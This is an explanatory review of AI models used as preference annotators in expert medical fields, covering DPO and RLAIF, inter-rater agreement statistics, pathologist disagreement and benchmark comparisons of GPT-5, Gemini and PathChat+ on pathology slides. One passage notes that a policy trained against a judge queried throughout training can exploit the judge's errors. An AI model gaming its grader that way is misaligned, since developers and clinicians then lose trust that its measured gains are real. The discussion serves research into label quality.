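# AI models as annotators in specialised fields: preference labels in pathology, medicine and other expert domains

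## How an AI model's verdict becomes a training signal

Developers tune language models using preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. People once supplied nearly all of these labels, but other models, called AI annotators, now supply many of them. An AI annotator is usually a general-purpose model rather than one trained for a particular profession. Such a model is a reasonable choice for judging a chatty reply or the summary of a forum post. It is a much less obvious choice in pathology, medicine, law or science, where telling the better answer from the worse may take knowledge or a trained eye that the model lacks.

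Suppose a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, receives a microscope image of a skin lesion and the question "What is the diagnosis?" One possible answer is a paragraph that describes nests of small dark cells, identifies the lesion as a trichoepithelioma (a benign tumour of the hair follicle), explains why such tumours can look alarming, and says the patient needs no further treatment. The other is just "Basal cell carcinoma." The image shows a thin cleft around each nest, where the tumour has pulled away from the surrounding tissue. This sign favours carcinoma, and the short answer is correct, so a patient sent home on the basis of the long answer would have an untreated cancer.

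### From two answers to a label

Both answers in a comparison can come from the same model, because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution and can therefore answer the same prompt in different ways. *STLLaVA-Med* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to medical images. For each of 10,000 images, the model being trained, called the policy, wrote a question and answered it twice, at sampling settings loose enough to make the answers differ. The researchers gave the image, the question and both answers to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose vision-language model, which they call a "simulated expert" in this role. They asked it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to give each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. The higher-scoring answer was labelled as the preferred one.

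On the skin lesion, instructions like these tend to favour the wrong answer, because the long paragraph has more detail and sounds more helpful. An annotator that misses the cleft has no reason to reject it. GPT-4o may have been poor at reading pathology images. When Sun and colleagues gave it the open questions from PathVQA, a pathology image test set, its answers contained 24% of the words in the reference answers, against 52% and 59% on two other medical image sets. (Word overlap is a crude measure, since it gives no credit for correct synonyms.) Training on GPT-4o's labels raised the policy's score on those pathology questions only from 10.4% to 11.9%, compared with a rise from 40.1% to 46.7% on one of the other sets. The annotator's difficulty with pathology images could explain the smaller gain, but a similar weakness in the policy could explain it equally well, and the numbers come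 from single runs.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to get a verdict from a model. The prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing cue for the preferred response. The researchers then read the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word, which gave a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. Because models tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A soft label keeps some of the model's uncertainty, which helps when there is reason for doubt, but a model that missed a relevant detail, such as a cleft, may still give one answer a high probability.

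### From a label to a changed policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the two standard ways of training on such labels. Both usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired contests, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the hidden score, or reward, and $P$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, and about 95% when $y_1$ scores 3 points higher.

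The older method first trains a separate reward model on the labelled pairs to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. During reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy under that penalised objective already determines the reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a score $s_\theta$ that the policy itself implies for each answer, and a loss $L$ that training can minimise directly:

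$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \,\big( \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma \big( s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l) \big)$$

The sum runs over all $N$ labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a vision-language model, the prompt includes the picture, and *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language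 Models* (2026) writes the prompt as an image $m$ and a text $q$.

Each update makes the winner more probable and the loser less so. At the start of training, the policy equals its frozen copy, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and every pair has the same weight. After that, pairs that the policy still ranks against the label get more weight. If the label is correct, this focuses training on the policy's mistakes. But in the mislabelled skin lesion example, a policy that has begun to favour the correct answer, "basal cell carcinoma", perhaps from other cases, is pushed away from it more strongly.

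The annotator's verdict affects this formula only by deciding which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. The formula includes neither the annotator's reasons nor any sign of whether it used the image. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes the move to AI labels as replacing the human preference probability with an AI proxy. The mathematics stays the same, but the policy now fits the AI's preferences, so the result depends on how well the proxy matches people and on the downstream effects of its biases.

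### Three formats of judgement

The verdicts described so far are pairwise, meaning the model chooses between two answers. In a pointwise verdict, the model scores one answer alone. In a pass-or-fail verdict, it judges whether the answer contains a defined fault, such as calling a malignant lesion benign.

Developers can convert one format into another, but they lose information. Sun and colleagues collected pointwise scores and kept only the winner, so a pair scored 9 and 8 yields the same label as a pair scored 9 and 2. *ProMedical* (2026), a paper on training medical models, criticises pairwise labels because they do not record how much better the winner is or how the annotator traded safety against helpfulness. It also criticises pointwise scores, because annotators differ considerably in how they use the scale. Scores are still convenient for reinforcement learning, since the policy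 needs a reward for each answer, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that pairwise judges do not readily provide one. Lee and colleagues tried using the annotator's 1-to-10 score directly as the reward, without a reward model.

The choice of format seems to alter the labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge the same 720 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways, by rating each answer separately and by choosing between them directly. Agreement between annotators was about equal in the two formats, which counts against the common belief that comparing is more reliable than rating. But the preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, with "no preference" counted as a possible choice. The study did not include expert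 material.

Pass-or-fail labels suit cases where ranking makes little sense. Lee and colleagues had human evaluators mark each reply as harmless or harmful because many replies were equally safe. In the skin lesion example, by contrast, one answer has a disqualifying fault. A single pass-or-fail question about malignancy would catch it, provided the annotator can answer the question.

### Where AI labels came from

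In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. By 2022 this was an established way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, and it required tens of thousands of human labels or more.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced some human preference labels with a model's. They showed the model a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. This gave 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. They kept 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets. The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

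Lee and colleagues at Google then ran the direct comparison that *Constitutional AI* had not. They trained some policies on human labels and others on labels from PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, and human evaluators judged the results. For summaries of Reddit posts, the baseline was a model fine-tuned on example summaries but not on preference labels. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to this baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither gap was statistically significant. Evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, against 76% from the one trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

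In the same study, the AI annotator matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with each other on 73 to 77% of them. But Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs on which the human rater felt highly confident, so the comparison probably favours the model. The type of task matters more here, because any careful reader can check a summary of a Reddit post against the post on the screen, but expert work often can't be checked that way. Lee and colleagues urged extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, and held that trained human experts should remain the gold standard there.

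AI labels have since become routine. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces their spread from cheap preference data to evaluation and then to rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes several uses. For the chat models, the developers combined preference pairs judged by a model with pairs that matched a strong model's answer with a weak one's. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored general chat answers between 0 and 1, with or without a reference answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the separate reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. Its developers instead trained the policy to grade answers using rubrics as well as write them, and they reduced human annotation to a small set. Because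 the annotator in such a design is the policy itself, it shares the policy's blind spots, and outside expertise enters mainly through the rubrics and those few human annotations.

An annotator's tastes can travel a long way through its labels. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, whose preference labels came from GPT-4o alone. DPO moved the model's choice of brands 8 percentage points towards GPT-4o's, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14, although the preference data contained almost no brand recommendations. (The researchers had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that wrote the labels.)

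### Perceiving, knowing and weighing

An annotator can misjudge the skin lesion in three ways. It may not see the cleft. It may see the cleft and describe it accurately without knowing that it favours carcinoma. Or it may know this and still weigh the faults badly, marking the right answer down for brevity as if that were comparable to missing a cancer. All three failures produce the same label, so the label does not show which ability was missing. The remedies differ, however, and a better description of the criteria will not help an annotator that cannot make out the image. With legal and clinical texts, perception is mostly not a problem, but the other two failures can still occur.

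Weighing is the easiest requirement to overlook because it looks like a matter of taste. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians relabelled medical questions from public collections of chatbot comparisons, with three labels for each pair of answers. Their choices matched those of the original users only 60 to 64% of the time. The physicians agreed with each other more often, though still only moderately. *ClinAlign* attributes the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. This is plausible, but some of the gap may come from differences in knowledge, since lay users cannot penalise errors they do not recognise.

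Clinicians consider more than accuracy when they choose between answers. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians entered their own queries and compared replies from two models 1,571 times. When they explained their choices, they cited depth, detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy. Perhaps both replies were usually accurate, so they chose by presentation. Even so, a clinician's preference does not guarantee that the chosen answer is correct, and an AI annotator trained to imitate such preferences could learn to favour detail without learning to check the medical content as a clinician would.

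### From AI judges to AI annotators

Most of the evidence about AI annotators in expert fields comes from studies of AI judges, models that grade answers in order to evaluate a system. It is reasonable to apply these findings to annotators, because a judge and an annotator may be the same model, given the same prompt and the same pair of answers. A judge that cannot recognise carcinoma in an evaluation will not recognise it while labelling training data. There is also a little direct evidence that better labels produce better policies. Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well their AI labels matched human ones, and the policy whose labels matched more closely won significantly more comparisons, though they acknowledge that two policies are not many.

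The inference weakens where training uses verdicts differently from evaluation. A judge that overrates long answers can still rank two systems correctly if both write at about the same length, but a policy trained on its labels can learn to write longer answers. Evaluations also often compare answers from separate systems, whereas an annotator often compares two samples from one policy, which may be much closer in quality. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* concludes from its experiments that accuracy on preference pairs and usefulness in training are distinct properties, and that researchers should measure them separately.

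*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that a judge which answers queries throughout training gives the policy repeated chances to exploit its errors. A fixed set of AI labels does not respond to the policy during training, and auditors can inspect the record, though systematic errors in the labels may be hard to find. The paper lists several clinical models trained on judges' scores, with gains on benchmarks and, in two reports, in blinded ratings by clinicians. None of the studies reports a prospective comparison that isolates the effect of a judge's labels from that of clinicians' labels, using clinical measures independent of the judge.

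## Measuring an AI annotator against experts who disagree

Without such a comparison, researchers mostly assess an AI annotator by how often its verdicts match an expert's. The resulting score depends not only on the annotator but also on the mix of cases, the formula used to calculate agreement, and how reliable the expert is.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose an expert and an AI judge each mark the same 100 medical answers as safe or unsafe.

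| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: safe** | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| **Expert: unsafe** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judge and the expert both passed 88 of the 100 answers and both rejected 4, so their percentage agreement is 92%. But the judge passed 6 of the 10 answers that the expert thought unsafe, and a judge that passed every answer without reading it would have scored 90%.

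Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own rate of "safe" verdicts but assigned verdicts at random. The expert's rate is 90% and the judge's is 94%, so $p_e = 0.90 \times 0.94 + 0.10 \times 0.06 = 0.852$, and kappa is about 0.46. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The judge that passes everything also scores 0.

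When nearly all cases belong to one class, though, a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa substantially. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope technique for breast cancer surgery, two pathologists made 146 paired evaluations. They agreed 97.3% of the time on whether tumour was present, with a kappa of 0.942, and 98.6% of the time on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment, with a kappa of only 0.651. These figures imply chance agreement of about 53% for tumour and 96% for suitability. Nearly every specimen must have been judged suitable, so two disagreements in 146 were enough to reduce kappa to 0.651.

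The statistician Kilem Gwet designed another coefficient, AC1, to avoid this drop. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two classes, $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of cases assigned to one of the classes, averaged over the two raters. In the table, $\pi$ is 0.92, which makes $p_e$ about 0.147 and AC1 about 0.91. As the mix of cases becomes more lopsided, AC1's chance term shrinks while kappa's grows.

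The same 100 answers give 92% raw agreement, a kappa of 0.46 and an AC1 of 0.91. All three are correct, but kappa and AC1 make different assumptions about how often raters would agree by guessing. AC1 would still be 0.89 for the judge that passes everything, which is a drawback in a safety check. If the annotator's job is to catch rare dangerous answers, the most useful figure is in the "unsafe" row of the table, where the judge caught 4 of 10, though ten unsafe answers are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

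Many clinical judgements use ordered classes, such as low, high and very high risk, and there a near miss matters less than a wild one. Weighted kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases that one rater puts in class $i$ and the other in class $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, an error of two classes counts four times as much as an error of one. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) had eleven models sort 30 invented patients into three risk classes, once in Portuguese and once in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct class 57% and 58% of the time. Their weighted kappas differed more, at 0.58 and 0.45, because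 8.5% of Llama's classifications were wrong by two classes and none of Gemini's were. Gwet's AC1 also has a weighted version, AC2.

### How expert error limits agreement

All of these coefficients measure agreement, and an expert can be wrong. Take questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and two raters who are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and whose errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

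$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Two experts who are each right 85% of the time will agree on 74.5% of cases. A judge that is right 70% of the time will agree with either expert on 64%. Even a perfect judge would agree with either expert on only 85%, so anyone who treated that expert's labels as the truth would count 15% of the judge's correct answers as errors. Agreement of 75% may therefore be a poor result or as good as a colleague's, depending on how accurate the expert is.

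Expert error also reduces the measured differences between judges. The 70% judge and the perfect judge differ by 30 points in accuracy but only 21 points in agreement with the 85% expert. If the expert were right 60% of the time, the agreement gap would shrink to 6 points, which a small study could easily miss.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the judge and the expert make errors independently. Some cases are hard for everybody, and a judge that learned from text written by clinicians may have picked up their mistakes. Suppose the judge at 70% is wrong on every case that the expert gets wrong, plus some others. The two then agree on 85% of cases, as often as the expert would agree with a perfect judge. If they are never wrong on the same case, they agree on only 55%. The same judge could agree with the expert at any rate in this range, so agreement with one expert is weak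 evidence of accuracy without some knowledge of which cases each gets wrong.

It may also be unclear what "correct" means. Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Pathology*, note that pathology image sets have few classes but fuzzy boundaries between grades of cancer. Near such a boundary, two careful experts can disagree without either making a demonstrable mistake.

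### How far experts differ

For pathology, a large and much-discussed measurement is that of Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. They asked 115 practising pathologists in eight US states to read 60 breast biopsies each, from a pool of 240, and compared the 6,900 readings with the consensus of three specialists. The readings matched the consensus 75.3% of the time, but the rate varied widely between diagnoses:

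| Consensus diagnosis | Readings that matched | Milder than consensus | More severe than consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia (abnormal growth short of cancer) | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | 4% | – |

The suggestion that nearly a quarter of diagnoses might be wrong frustrated many pathologists, according to *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, a trade-press roundtable in CLP. They had reason to object, because Elmore and colleagues had deliberately oversampled difficult diagnoses. Atypia made up 30% of their cases, against 4 to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. The participants also had only one slide per case and could not order further stains or ask a colleague. The 75.3% figure therefore does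 not measure how often pathologists err in everyday practice. For testing an AI annotator, the breakdown by diagnosis matters more than the average, because one pathologist's label is a fairly solid standard for invasive cancer but a very weak one for atypia.

The pathologists could tell to some extent when their readings were less reliable. Their readings matched the consensus 63% of the time when they wanted a second opinion and 82% of the time when they did not. Experience helped only modestly. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the consensus 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read 20 or more.

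Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier figures showing that pathologists who reread their own cases after six months gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of in situ carcinomas and 53% of cases with atypia. These rates are close to those that Elmore and colleagues found between individual pathologists and the panel. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from borderline cases, where even a single reader may change their diagnosis, and less from rival schools of interpretation.

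Pathologists also disagree about pigmented skin lesions. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists at a melanoma centre reviewed 121 lesions that other pathologists had diagnosed. Kappa between the first and second opinions was 0.48, and the specialists changed five diagnoses from benign mole to melanoma. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* cites a study with higher agreement, in which 16 melanoma experts read 48 lesions and had a mean weighted kappa of 0.70 to 0.72. Specialists may well agree more with one another, but the researchers in that study first mapped each diagnosis to one of a few ordered classes, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The two results therefore do not show how much of the difference is due to skill.

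Clinicians also disagree about written cases, where differences in perception cannot be the cause. Ferreira Santos and colleagues gave their 30 patient descriptions to eight physicians, two of them cardiologists, and compared their answers with those of a three-cardiologist panel. The physicians' weighted kappas against the panel ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and the figure for all eight together was 0.52. Their agreement with one another, measured by AC2, was 0.44. A published guideline determines the correct class, using a risk formula for most patients, so the spread is hard to attribute to personal preference. Some physicians may have estimated the risk while others calculated it.

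Experts may agree very little when they rate the quality of a text. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026) had seven models explain 23 Japanese pathology reports for a new resident. Five pathologists and three clinicians rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For each model, the paper measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the explanations rather than from the raters or noise. The highest single-rater ICC for any model was 0.138 among the pathologists and 0.226 among the clinicians.

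Averaging over raters helps, because their idiosyncrasies partly cancel. The ICC of an average of $k$ raters is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the ICC for one rater. With five pathologists, 0.138 becomes 0.444, as Kawai and colleagues report. Reaching 0.8 would take about 25. There is some excuse for the raters, since one model's explanations may all have been of similar quality, which leaves little variation for anyone to detect. The scale also mixed medical errors with the need for rewording. But preference labels for open-ended answers mix the same things.

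Some disagreement between experts comes from applying different standards rather than from noise. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists reviewed 50 invented lung cancer cases of the kind discussed by a molecular tumour board, where specialists match treatments to a tumour's mutations. Each case came with a proposed drug, which the oncologists labelled "Supported", "Partially Supported", "Unsupported" or "Insufficient Information". The cases were deliberately hard, and 30 were chosen because AI systems disagreed about them. The oncologists agreed on 34 of the 50, a kappa of 0.553. They differed on only one of the 20 cases where the drug was plainly unsupported. Most of the other disagreements were about how much information is enough. One oncologist applied the study's definitions strictly and wanted the patient's fitness and earlier treatment on record,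 while the other was often content with the molecular evidence. Averaging the labels of more oncologists would not resolve this difference, because it is about which rule to apply.

### Choosing a reference standard

If experts differ this much, the choice of reference standard can determine how good an annotator looks. A single expert is the cheapest and riskiest standard. In the study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, a judge that reproduced the cardiology panel's answers perfectly would have had a weighted kappa of 0.93 against one physician and 0.15 against another.

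A majority vote removes some of the errors that experts make independently. If three experts are each right 85% of the time on a two-way question, and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But a vote doesn't remove errors that most of the experts share. In one case from the study by Elmore and colleagues, two of the three panel members missed a tiny focus of invasive cancer when they read the slide alone, so a vote would have recorded the wrong diagnosis. The panel confirmed the invasion when they met and looked at the slide again.

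In an adjudicated panel, experts first judge alone and then discuss the cases on which they differ. Discussion can draw everyone's attention to a missed detail, although a confident member can also talk the others into an error. In Elmore and colleagues' study, all three panel members gave the same initial diagnosis in just 75% of cases, and their separate readings of atypia matched their later consensus 80% of the time. Elmore and colleagues concede that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients any better than the participants' do. In 17 of the 240 cases, the panel had been split at first and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Substituting the most common diagnosis in those cases hardly changed the overall agreement.

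A molecular test offers evidence that does not depend on a pathologist's visual judgment. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* argues that melanoma diagnosis needs such evidence because the accepted gold standard is still a pathologist's subjective reading of the tissue. But a molecular marker also has an error rate, and one validated against pathologists' diagnoses may reproduce some of their errors.

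The patient's outcome is the standard closest to the goal of medicine, but it's also the hardest to use. It can take years to observe, and treatment makes it harder to interpret. If a surgeon completely removes a suspicious mole and nothing comes back, that doesn't show whether the mole was a melanoma. Outcomes and molecular tests also can't settle which of two correct explanations is clearer or more suitably cautious, so expert opinion is the only standard for that part of a preference label.

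### Whether matching experts is enough to replace them

Since experts disagree, it seems unfair to demand perfect agreement from a model. One could argue that a model can take an expert's place if it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. Two statistical tests formalise this standard. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each human annotator in turn and compares how well the model and that person agree with the remaining annotators, with a small allowance in the model's favour because it costs less. If the model does better than at least half of the annotators after this allowance, replacement is justified under the test.

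That procedure needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a version that takes a few human labels for each item (for example, three), replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel gets worse. By default, it tolerates a 10% increase in disagreement. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them medical. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations.

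There is some evidence that passing the test indicates accuracy, from a dataset of everyday photographs with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. So agreement is a good stand-in for accuracy on a task where humans are right 94% of the time.

The argument is weaker in medicine, because annotators with equal agreement rates can make different kinds of errors. Suppose two pathologists read 100 skin lesions and disagree on eight borderline moles. A model sides with each of them on four of the moles, but it also calls four obvious carcinomas benign. It disagrees with each pathologist on eight lesions, so all three pairs have 92% agreement, but only the model missed cancers that both pathologists recognised.

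Ferreira Santos and colleagues found a hint of this in real data. In their results table, eight of the eleven models match or exceed the clinicians' pooled weighted kappa of 0.52, although their text gives the number as five. Three of those eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, sometimes erred by two classes, confusing low-to-moderate with very high risk, which no clinician did in 240 ratings. Each of the three made only one or two such errors in 60 ratings, and because each patient was described in two languages, two errors could come from one patient. A firmer finding is that ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. An annotator with this bias would tend to prefer answers that reassure the patient.

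The clearest case is the tumour board study, in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, worked from a checklist that defined all four labels. On the 50 cases that the oncologists reviewed, its kappa against the study's reference labels was 0.451, compared with 0.553 for the less strict oncologist. By kappa alone, the model is somewhat worse than a specialist but in the same range. But ten of the cases were "Partially Supported", meaning that the drug suits the tumour but an oncologist should first consider something about the patient, such as poor general health. The same oncologist recognised eight of them, while GPT-4o called all ten "Unsupported". Across the whole benchmark it missed all 60 such cases, calling 31 "Supported" and 29 "Unsupported". As an annotator, it could not have reliably preferred the answer that recommends the drug with the proper caution, and collecting more labels from it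 would not have fixed this.

Weaknesses in the human panel also weaken a replacement test. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the model limits every such test. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale like kappa's, so a pass means very little when the humans barely agree. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The pathologists who rated explanations in Japan might not have met that condition, though their agreement was measured with ICC, a different coefficient.

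The test by Omar and colleagues replaces one label in a panel of three with the model's, so the two remaining human experts could still outvote it on an obvious carcinoma. An AI annotator usually labels the training pairs alone, with no experts to outvote it.

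## Pathology: what general-purpose models see in a slide and how they grade answers about it

An AI annotator that labels alone has to find the evidence for its judgment in the image, and in pathology it usually receives much less of that evidence than a pathologist does.

### From a glass slide to a few small pictures

A pathologist starts with a very thin slice of tissue on a glass slide. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so the laboratory colours it, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. At low magnification, the pathologist looks at how the tissue is organised, for example whether a growth has a smooth edge or infiltrates its surroundings. At high magnification, they look at individual cells. They move back and forth until the two views fit together. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) describes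 this as pattern recognition that relies heavily on experience and tacit knowledge. The pathologist usually also knows some of the patient's history and can order more tests if the first stain leaves doubt. Other stains highlight particular structures, immunohistochemistry uses antibodies to show which proteins the cells make, and molecular tests look for mutations.

Most vision-language models can't take in a whole slide. In *One state, many questions*, Ge and Qiu (2026) cut 10,712 scanned cancer slides into 256-by-256-pixel tiles. The median slide had about 14,000 tiles, or more than 900 million pixels. In *DALPHIN*, a model received up to four selected regions for each question, plus a low-resolution overview of each slide they came from. No image was larger than about a million pixels, and five images of that size contain about 0.5% as many pixels as Ge and Qiu's median slide.

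Lems and colleagues told the models which tissue was shown, except when this was the question, but generally gave them no patient history or test results. A pathologist had already selected the regions, so the models didn't have to search a slide for a small focus of cancer. An AI annotator that labels answers about preselected images works under similar conditions.

### Three models and 31 pathologists

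Lems and colleagues collected 300 cases, with 1,236 images and 130 diagnoses, from institutions in six countries. They included only cases that a pathologist could diagnose from H&E or one other common stain. The correct answers came from the pathologist who contributed the case, who had the full slides, the history and any test results. The questions asked which organ the tissue came from, whether it contained a tumour, whether the tumour was benign or malignant, and what the diagnosis was. Each case also had its own multiple-choice question, and most had their own open-ended question.

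The models tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, and PathChat+, which is specialised in pathology. They were compared with 31 pathologists in ten countries. On a subset of 115 cases, one expert in the relevant branch of pathology and three non-experts answered from the same pictures as the models. The non-experts were residents or recently qualified pathologists who did not routinely work in that branch.

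GPT-5 did not differ significantly from the experts on one of the six tasks, Gemini on two and PathChat+ on four. But a non-significant difference does not prove equality, and some of these differences were large. One of Gemini's two tasks was telling benign from malignant tumours, where its kappa was 0.620 and the experts' was 0.775. With only 78 tumours to classify, the 95% intervals ran from 0.47 to 0.77 for Gemini and from 0.63 to 0.89 for the experts, so the data fit a wide gap about as well as no gap. The results on the 115 cases give a better idea of the distances:

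| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PathChat+ | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ recognition (score from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tumours recognised as tumours | 72% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Other lesions recognised as non-tumours | 86% | 50% | 78% | 78% | 92% |
| Benign or malignant (kappa) | 0.377 | 0.620 | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0.775 |
| Diagnosis (similarity to the correct text) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

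The two general-purpose models erred in opposite directions. GPT-5 missed more than a quarter of the tumours, while Gemini found nearly all of them but also saw a tumour in half of the lesions that were something else, such as inflammation. The same pattern appeared when the models classified all 224 eligible tumours in the full set as benign, malignant, in situ or uncertain:

| | Malignant lesions called benign | Benign lesions called malignant |
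|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9% | 19.6% |
| PathChat+ | 10.8% | 16.1% |

These percentages imply that GPT-5 called 53 of 158 malignant tumours benign. Pathologists made such reversals less often, and when they were wrong, they more often chose one of the intermediate classes. PathChat+ never used the intermediate classes, though only ten tumours in the set belonged to them.

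If these models judge answers as they diagnose, their preference labels will show the same tendencies. For the skin lesion from the first section, an annotator with GPT-5's tendency would be more likely to choose the benign trichoepithelioma, and one with Gemini's tendency the carcinoma. Training on GPT-5's labels would then push a policy towards missing cancers, and training on Gemini's towards diagnosing cancers that aren't there.

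In one *DALPHIN* case, GPT-5 and Gemini both misdiagnosed an actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can develop into cancer. They then declined to answer the multiple-choice question about it, on the grounds that the question did not apply to the lesion they had diagnosed. Both models also scored higher on the multiple-choice questions when each question came in a fresh conversation, without their earlier answers, which is consistent with a wrong diagnosis affecting later answers. A model used as an annotator could reject a correct answer in the same way if it had already misdiagnosed the slide.

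The comparison has some weaknesses. Three of PathChat+'s developers co-wrote the study and ran their own model on the test, while other team members ran GPT-5 and Gemini. The researchers queried the general-purpose models in September 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. Lems and colleagues also scored free-text diagnoses by their similarity to the correct text, which can miss clinically important differences between similar phrases.

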